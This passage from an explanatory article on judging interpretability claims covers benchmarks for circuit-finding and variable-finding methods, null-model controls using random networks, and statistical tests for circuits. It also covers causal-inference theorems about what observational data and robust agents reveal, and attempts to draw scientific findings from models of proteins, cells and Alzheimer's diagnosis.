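The random ranking scored 0.44 rather than the 0.5 expected on average, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little. But exact patching ranked true edges far worse than chance in the model with the known circuit, despite having the best CMD in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it used fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, and those results may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Both scores could be right, since the networks differ, but a low CMD in GPT-2 did not predict which methods would find the true edges in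 the other model.

A circuit can also have a high CPR without fully describing how the model answers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later reported a CPR of 3.2 for the leading version of EAP on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did, with both measured relative to the ablated model. The circuits must therefore omit components that normally weaken this preference, though they may still show which components help the model answer.

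The variable track uses interchange interventions. One test proposes the carry, which people use in two-digit addition, as the variable. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS produced the expected change in only 31% of cases in Gemma-2, which was no better than chance, and 52% in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly.

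Results were better for another proposal, that a model answers a multiple-choice question by working out the position of the right choice and then looking up the letter there. Suppose one question has choices A to D and the fourth is right, while another has different letters and the second choice, labelled R, is right. Copying the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, while copying the letter should make it answer R. In Gemma-2, DAS averaged 79% for the position and 95% for the letter.

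DAS had the best results overall, but it is the only baseline that uses the proposed algorithm to construct its features. The others only select from existing features, and sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary activations. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that these methods can find a variable without someone first proposing it.

Entries in the 2025 shared task improved some of the scores, but Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. One team averaged the results of four circuit-finding methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for the leading version of EAP. Another team filtered out edges whose effect changed direction when the examples changed. Its CMD was 0.08 or lower on most of the tests it entered, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where an existing method had scored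 0.13.

In the variable track, adding non-linear operations to DAS raised its average accuracy for the country of a city from 58% to 70% in Llama-3.1, but made no difference for the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, as non-linear alignment maps did on untrained networks. They call for more controls. An obvious one is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the model.

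### The dead salmon

In the best-known control of this kind, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs.

The analysis tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some were almost certain to pass by chance. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

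In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues did something similar with the language model BERT after giving it random weights. They ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each review. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect the correlations to survive that correction.

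They also trained a simple classifier on the activations, and it predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance. A stricter threshold would not necessarily remove this result, because the activations contain information that predicts sentiment. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, and the classifier can learn which word goes with which kind of review. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to judge sentiment.

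Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researchers ran many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a straight line has to describe a curve.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, such as circuits through either of two neurons that copy the same input.
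- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** Researchers show that a classifier can read a concept from the activations, then report that the network computes it.

The BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models can expose much of the mismatch. Neither deals with non-identifiability, because an explanation can outperform every null model while other explanations fit the data equally well.

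Their basic test compares a trained network with B null models. They run the same method on each and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

A small p means null models rarely do as well. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

A sentiment classifier beat guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but its performance did not differ significantly at any layer from that of classifiers trained on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

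The choice of null model determines what the test measures. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. They kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison shows what the trained layers add to the embeddings. To test whether the model learned anything about geography in training, the researchers would have to randomise the embeddings too.

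### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

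A language model described what activated each feature in a sample of 100 from each autoencoder. It then read text with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random versions.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Scores fell to near chance, which shows that the language model was not simply accepting every description. An ordinary random network does represent each word consistently, so a feature in it can respond to one word and be described accurately.

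Features from trained and random models differed in a way that the scores did not measure. In trained models, features in later layers depended less on a single token, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract things. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The gap in scores was also larger for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score is not enough evidence that a feature reflects a learned computation. Given these differences, they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained networks.

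Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried the opposite control. They used trained language models but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. In one baseline the directions of the features were random, and in another the patterns that activated them were. A third baseline let the directions change a little during training. The baselines scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders:

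| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is only partly random, because its features have considerable room to learn. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet this requirement and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The baselines with completely fixed parts are a cleaner test because those parts cannot learn.

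Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although the reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

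When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other designs recovered almost none but still scored roughly 67% on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier artificial tests were easier because they often had only about twice as many features as dimensions.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

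A circuit's score needs a comparison too, because 0.8 means little unless we know what other circuits score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. They tested six circuits from the literature. The circuits that people had built into a network had these properties, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees.

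One simple comparison uses random circuits of the same size. Suppose a search returns 200 edges with a circuit faithfulness of 0.80 on new prompts. We draw 99 random sets of 200 edges from the same network, and two of them score at least 0.80. Then

p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03

At the 5% level, we would reject the hypothesis that the search did no better than choosing edges at random. But even a mediocre search should pass this test, because 200 edges chosen at random from a network of 32,000 will often fail to connect the input to the output.

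A harder test is to run the whole search again on networks with random weights. Circuit faithfulness is a poor score for this test because a random network has almost no behaviour to reproduce. If its logit difference were 0.02 when intact and 0.01 when ablated, a circuit with a difference of 0.05 would score (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.02 − 0.01), or 4. A better score would be how often the circuit and its network give the same name the higher logit.

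Suppose our 200-edge circuit matches the trained network on 90% of prompts. We run the same search on 99 random networks, and in 24 of them it finds a circuit that matches its own network at least as often. Then p is (24 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.25, so the 90% agreement is weak evidence that the search found something the network had learned. This could happen in practice, since exhaustive searches like those on the XOR networks have also found many explanations in random networks.

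The two results are compatible. The edges matter more than edges chosen at random, but the same search often finds equally good circuits in networks that have learned nothing. Researchers who test several circuits need more null models. With 20 circuits, a simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 20, giving 0.0025 for each circuit, and a p-value that low requires at least 399 null models.

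Many controls take less compute than retraining a language model. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at one layer, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained version of the model. In 2026, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a challenge to recheck published interpretability results, including against random and trivial baselines, and encouraged negative results.

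### Stating the assumptions

Even a result that beats a null model supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu list common kinds of evidence and the assumptions that each leaves untested:

| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patch did not work through a dormant or parallel pathway, and the circuit includes every relevant pathway |
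| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Activating a feature changes behaviour | The feature is one of the network's own variables and does not divide into smaller ones |
| Distributed alignment search | Swaps usually give the predicted output | The search found a real correspondence instead of creating one |
| Probing with ablation | Removing a component does or doesn't change behaviour | The concept is in one place, and the ablation removes all of it |

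None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a score such as circuit faithfulness as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three others did so in part. The remaining two distinguished the score from the assumptions, and both were mainly about the weaknesses of existing methods. Lin and Liu judged that none of the ten included a test that could refute its assumptions, though three included partial checks.

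Lin and Liu's second audit found no such section in 30 papers either, but it relied on abstracts, which would rarely mention one. The two people who classified the papers agreed on how much each paper disclosed only 57% of the time. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

The audit of ten papers can't show how common the problem is across the field, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them. Researchers can also state their assumptions without giving them a separate section. The audit is evidence of a gap in how researchers report their work, but it doesn't measure how many of their claims are false.

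Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to follow economists, who normally state the assumptions they need to identify a causal effect from their data. For the indirect-object circuit, researchers would state that they assume the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching did not activate a parallel one, and the logit difference measures the behaviour they care about. They would also say what result would count against each assumption. Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that stating assumptions could become a formality, and want reviewers to check the substance.

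### A checklist for judging a claim

1. Does the claim say that information is present, that a component affects the output, or that the component carries out a particular step? Does the evidence support that claim or only a weaker one?
2. Who chose the variables, examples, contrasting inputs and cutoff, and does the result survive reasonable changes to them?
3. Has the method found the right answer in networks with a known mechanism, and how closely do those networks resemble this one?
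4. How well does the same method score on a suitable null model, and did the researchers correct for the number of things they tried?
5. Does the explanation predict the results of new interventions on new inputs?
6. Which rival explanations did the researchers test, and which remain?
7. What assumptions does the claim need, and what result would show that one of them is false?

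## From a model's mechanism to causes in the world

An explanation can do well on every item of this checklist and still be wrong about the world, because it describes only the network. This matters when researchers interpret a network that makes medical or biological predictions, hoping to learn about the disease or the cell.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and that 80 of them have a fever, as do 90 of the other 900. A patient with a fever has an 80/170 (47%) chance of infection, and a patient without one has a 20/830 (about 2%) chance. A network trained to predict infection from these patients' temperatures learns to output these two probabilities. A researcher then runs the network on a patient with a fever, but replaces the activation that represents fever with its value for a patient without one. The output falls from 47% to 2%, which shows that the network uses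 fever to make its prediction.

Suppose all 170 feverish patients take a drug that lowers their temperature and does nothing else. The network's output falls to 2% for each of them, just as it did after the patch, so it predicts about four infections among them, but 80 of them are still infected. Lowering the fever doesn't cure the infection, because the infection causes the fever and not the reverse.

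Patching could not have revealed this. A network that predicted infection from contact with a sick relative would respond to patching in the same way, although preventing the contact would prevent infections. In both networks, the input causes the prediction. Whether the fever or the contact also causes the infection is a question about a different structural causal model, on which the researcher has not intervened.

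### What observations leave open

The fever network learned from records of what happened, without experiments. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which such records make a drug that lowers overall survival look beneficial. Some patients are naturally resistant to a disease. These patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.

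The doctors in this example are choosing well, since about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died if they had taken the drug. But a network that predicted survival from treatment alone would learn survival rates of 74% with the drug and 32% without it. A perfect account of that network would include an arrow from treatment to higher predicted survival, and a doctor who gave everyone the drug on that basis would kill patients who would have survived without it.

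Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that this gap is normal. In almost every structural causal model, data from one level of Pearl's ladder leave some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also notes that, without further assumptions, there are no exceptions for the step from observations to interventions.

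The proof constructs a second system that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, patients fall into four groups of equal size:

| Group | Normally treated? | Recovers if untreated? | Recovers if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes |

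In the records, half of the treated patients recover (group B), and so do half of the untreated ones (group C). The records would look the same if the treatment had no effect and separate coin tosses decided who was treated and who recovered. In this example, however, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, because group D would recover too.

A network trained on either set of records would learn the same thing, because training has access only to the records. So no method of reading its weights could reveal which kind of system the records came from. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that observational data can leave out a lot of causal information. In one family of systems with n variables, a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering every interventional question takes a number of bits that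 grows with n².

The theorem does not rule out learning causes from observations with the help of assumptions, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. The faithfulness condition, for example, would exclude the system with four groups, where treatment and recovery are independent although one affects the other. The theorem also does not prevent a language model from repeating causal facts from its training text, which includes reports of experiments.

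### An agent that copes with every change

The fever network went wrong as soon as patients took a drug that lowered their temperature. To keep making good predictions after this and every similar change, a system would need to treat a fever that a drug has suppressed differently from one that never started. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system with this ability must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design or training. Their theorem has several conditions:

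- The agent makes a decision to earn a reward, and the decision does not change the environment variables that affect the reward. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, but treating one usually does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single rule works everywhere.
- The agent decides well after any local intervention on any environment variable. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing it at 3 or adding 1 to it. The agent must also decide well under any lottery among such interventions.
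- The environment variables satisfy causal sufficiency, though the agent need not observe all of them.

The theorem holds even if the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes can also cope with announced ones.

If the agent always makes the best decision, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the reward, directly or indirectly. If its average reward falls short of the best possible by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may then lack weak arrows but contains no false ones. The theorem holds for almost all environments. It can fail, for example, when a variable affects how much the reward fluctuates but not its average, because changing that variable would never change the best decision.

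The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, give a small example whose numbers we can apply to the grill. Suppose that the wind blows the flame out on 70% of evenings when the gas is low and on 10% when it is high. An agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether the flame is out. An experimenter who sees only its guesses can find both percentages:

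1. She announces a lottery. With probability q, someone sets the gas to low. Otherwise, someone keeps the flame alight. The flame is then out with probability 0.7q.
2. She raises q from 0 to 1. The agent switches its guess from "lit" to "out" when 0.7q passes one half, which happens at q = 5/7.
3. She works backwards. One half divided by 5/7 is 0.7, so the flame goes out 70% of the time when the gas is low.
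4. She repeats this with the gas set to high. The agent would now guess "lit" throughout, so the other outcome of the lottery has to be that someone puts the flame out. The switch comes at q = 5/9, from which she calculates 10%.

Setting the gas changes the chance that the flame goes out, so the gas affects the flame. She has learned this from one variable, the agent's guess, without seeing the flame.

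Richens and Everitt suggest using this to study diseases that doctors can treat but not observe directly. A researcher could cure one disease, watch how a doctor's decisions about pain relief change, and work out from this how the diseases affect each other. They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables. Even when the agent's shortfall could be as large as 30% of the difference in reward between its two options, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the arrow's direction.

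### Where the experimental information comes from

The two theorems are compatible because Richens and Everitt assume an agent that already makes good decisions under interventions, and do not show that training can produce one. If neither the training data nor further assumptions determine the causal graph, no training method can guarantee such an agent. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new environments.

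The agent's knowledge must therefore come from experiments in its training, from assumptions built into its design, or from both. To recover that knowledge, the experimenter has to know what the environment variables are and how the reward depends on them. She must also be able to change the variables or tell the agent about changes to them, but she does not have to propose any causal arrows between the variables.

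*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves things around. It also gives conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best decisions for other agents in the same environment. The algorithm relies on an agent that makes optimal decisions, which real agents seldom do.

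Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue new goals in one fixed environment. They prove that an agent that succeeds at goals with many steps must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If P is one of these probabilities, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

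Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can achieve in sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The result does not hold for agents that optimize only for the next step, because such an agent can behave perfectly while its decisions give no information about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested a similar method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was low and fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though it failed completely at some goals. The experimental information came from the records the agent learned from, which were of random actions and therefore of randomised experiments.

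Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose the gas level and the flame both change within one time step. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination of gas level and flame is after each action, and these probabilities are usually compatible with either one causing the other. The agent would need to know which causes which only if someone intervened on the gas or the flame separately.

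Richens and colleagues also warn that reasoning in interpretability may be circular. Researchers sometimes conclude that a network contains a model of the world because its behaviour changes sensibly when they alter its internal representation. In one study that Richens and Everitt cite, researchers altered a network's representation of an Othello board, and its predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring this kind of consistency comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. The objection seems weaker when researchers measure the response instead of assuming it, but the Othello experiment still changes the network's representation of the board rather than the board itself.

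### Mechanisms found in scientific models

Most scientific prediction models are not agents that make good decisions after every intervention, so these theorems don't guarantee that the models contain the right causes. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews attempts to learn science by interpreting such models and reports mixed results. In the protein model ESM-2, for example, sparse autoencoders found features that match binding sites and common structural patterns. Researchers could recognise these features because biologists already knew about the sites and patterns.

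In the clearest failure, which Posner and colleagues describe, Vafa and others trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests showed that they consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. These tests needed no new experiment because physicists already knew the right mechanism. Even a perfect account of these networks would not have led anyone to the law of gravity, because the networks did not use it.

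Results from single-cell models are harder to judge. Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells, and biologists would like to use them to map which genes regulate which others. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) tested, partly with causal interventions, whether the models' attention patterns add anything to ordinary statistics on gene activity. It found that attention mainly captures co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells, rather than a distinct signal of regulation. Co-expression doesn't show that one gene regulates the other, because a third gene could control both.

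Posner and colleagues also cite a study in which such models predicted the effects of altering a gene's activity no better than simpler baselines did. This test addresses the causal question more directly than any experiment inside the network.

Two other studies of single-cell models are more positive. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traced how sparse autoencoder features affect one another and judged about 53% of the results biologically coherent. This figure depends partly on the researchers' choices, since training the autoencoders on several tissues raised coherence by 16 percentage points without any change to the model being interpreted. Coherence with known biology is also a poor test of a new mechanism, because a real discovery might not fit what biologists already believe.

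*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) found a geometric structure inside scGPT that corresponds to blood cell development. The researchers were looking for this kind of structure after an earlier study had found a biological one in another model. They extracted it as a separate algorithm and compressed it into a smaller, more readable form. They describe it as the first competitive algorithm obtained by interpreting a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). The algorithm is useful if it organises cells correctly, but that does not establish what makes a cell develop one way rather than another.

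The closest case to a discovery without a human hypothesis concerns Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, built a model called Pleiades that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in blood. According to the trade publication GEN, the model analyses methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA. In January 2026, Goodfire reported that it had examined the model's internals and identified fragment length as an important signal. People chose blood DNA as the input and supplied the diagnoses, but Goodfire presents fragment length as a new class of Alzheimer's marker that came from the model.

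To test this, Goodfire trained a much simpler classifier on fragment lengths alone. Its AUROC was 0.78, which means it would score a randomly chosen person with the disease higher than a randomly chosen person without it 78% of the time. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page adds that the classifier also worked on an independent group of people, and calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

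These tests support a claim about prediction, but they do not test whether the process that alters the fragments contributes to Alzheimer's or whether the disease alters the fragments, as an infection causes a fever. The direction of causation may not matter for diagnosis, since a fever is a useful sign of infection without being its cause, but it matters a great deal for treatment.

Interpreting a model can still help researchers choose what to test. Goodfire says that Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate particular markers experimentally. In genetics, about 20,000 human genes give nearly 400 million ordered pairs in which one gene might regulate the other, so a list of 100 candidates would be valuable even if only 10 were right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating mechanisms found in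 models as hypotheses that still need independent tests in the field they concern. To test whether one gene regulates another, for example, researchers would suppress the first gene in real cells and measure the second.
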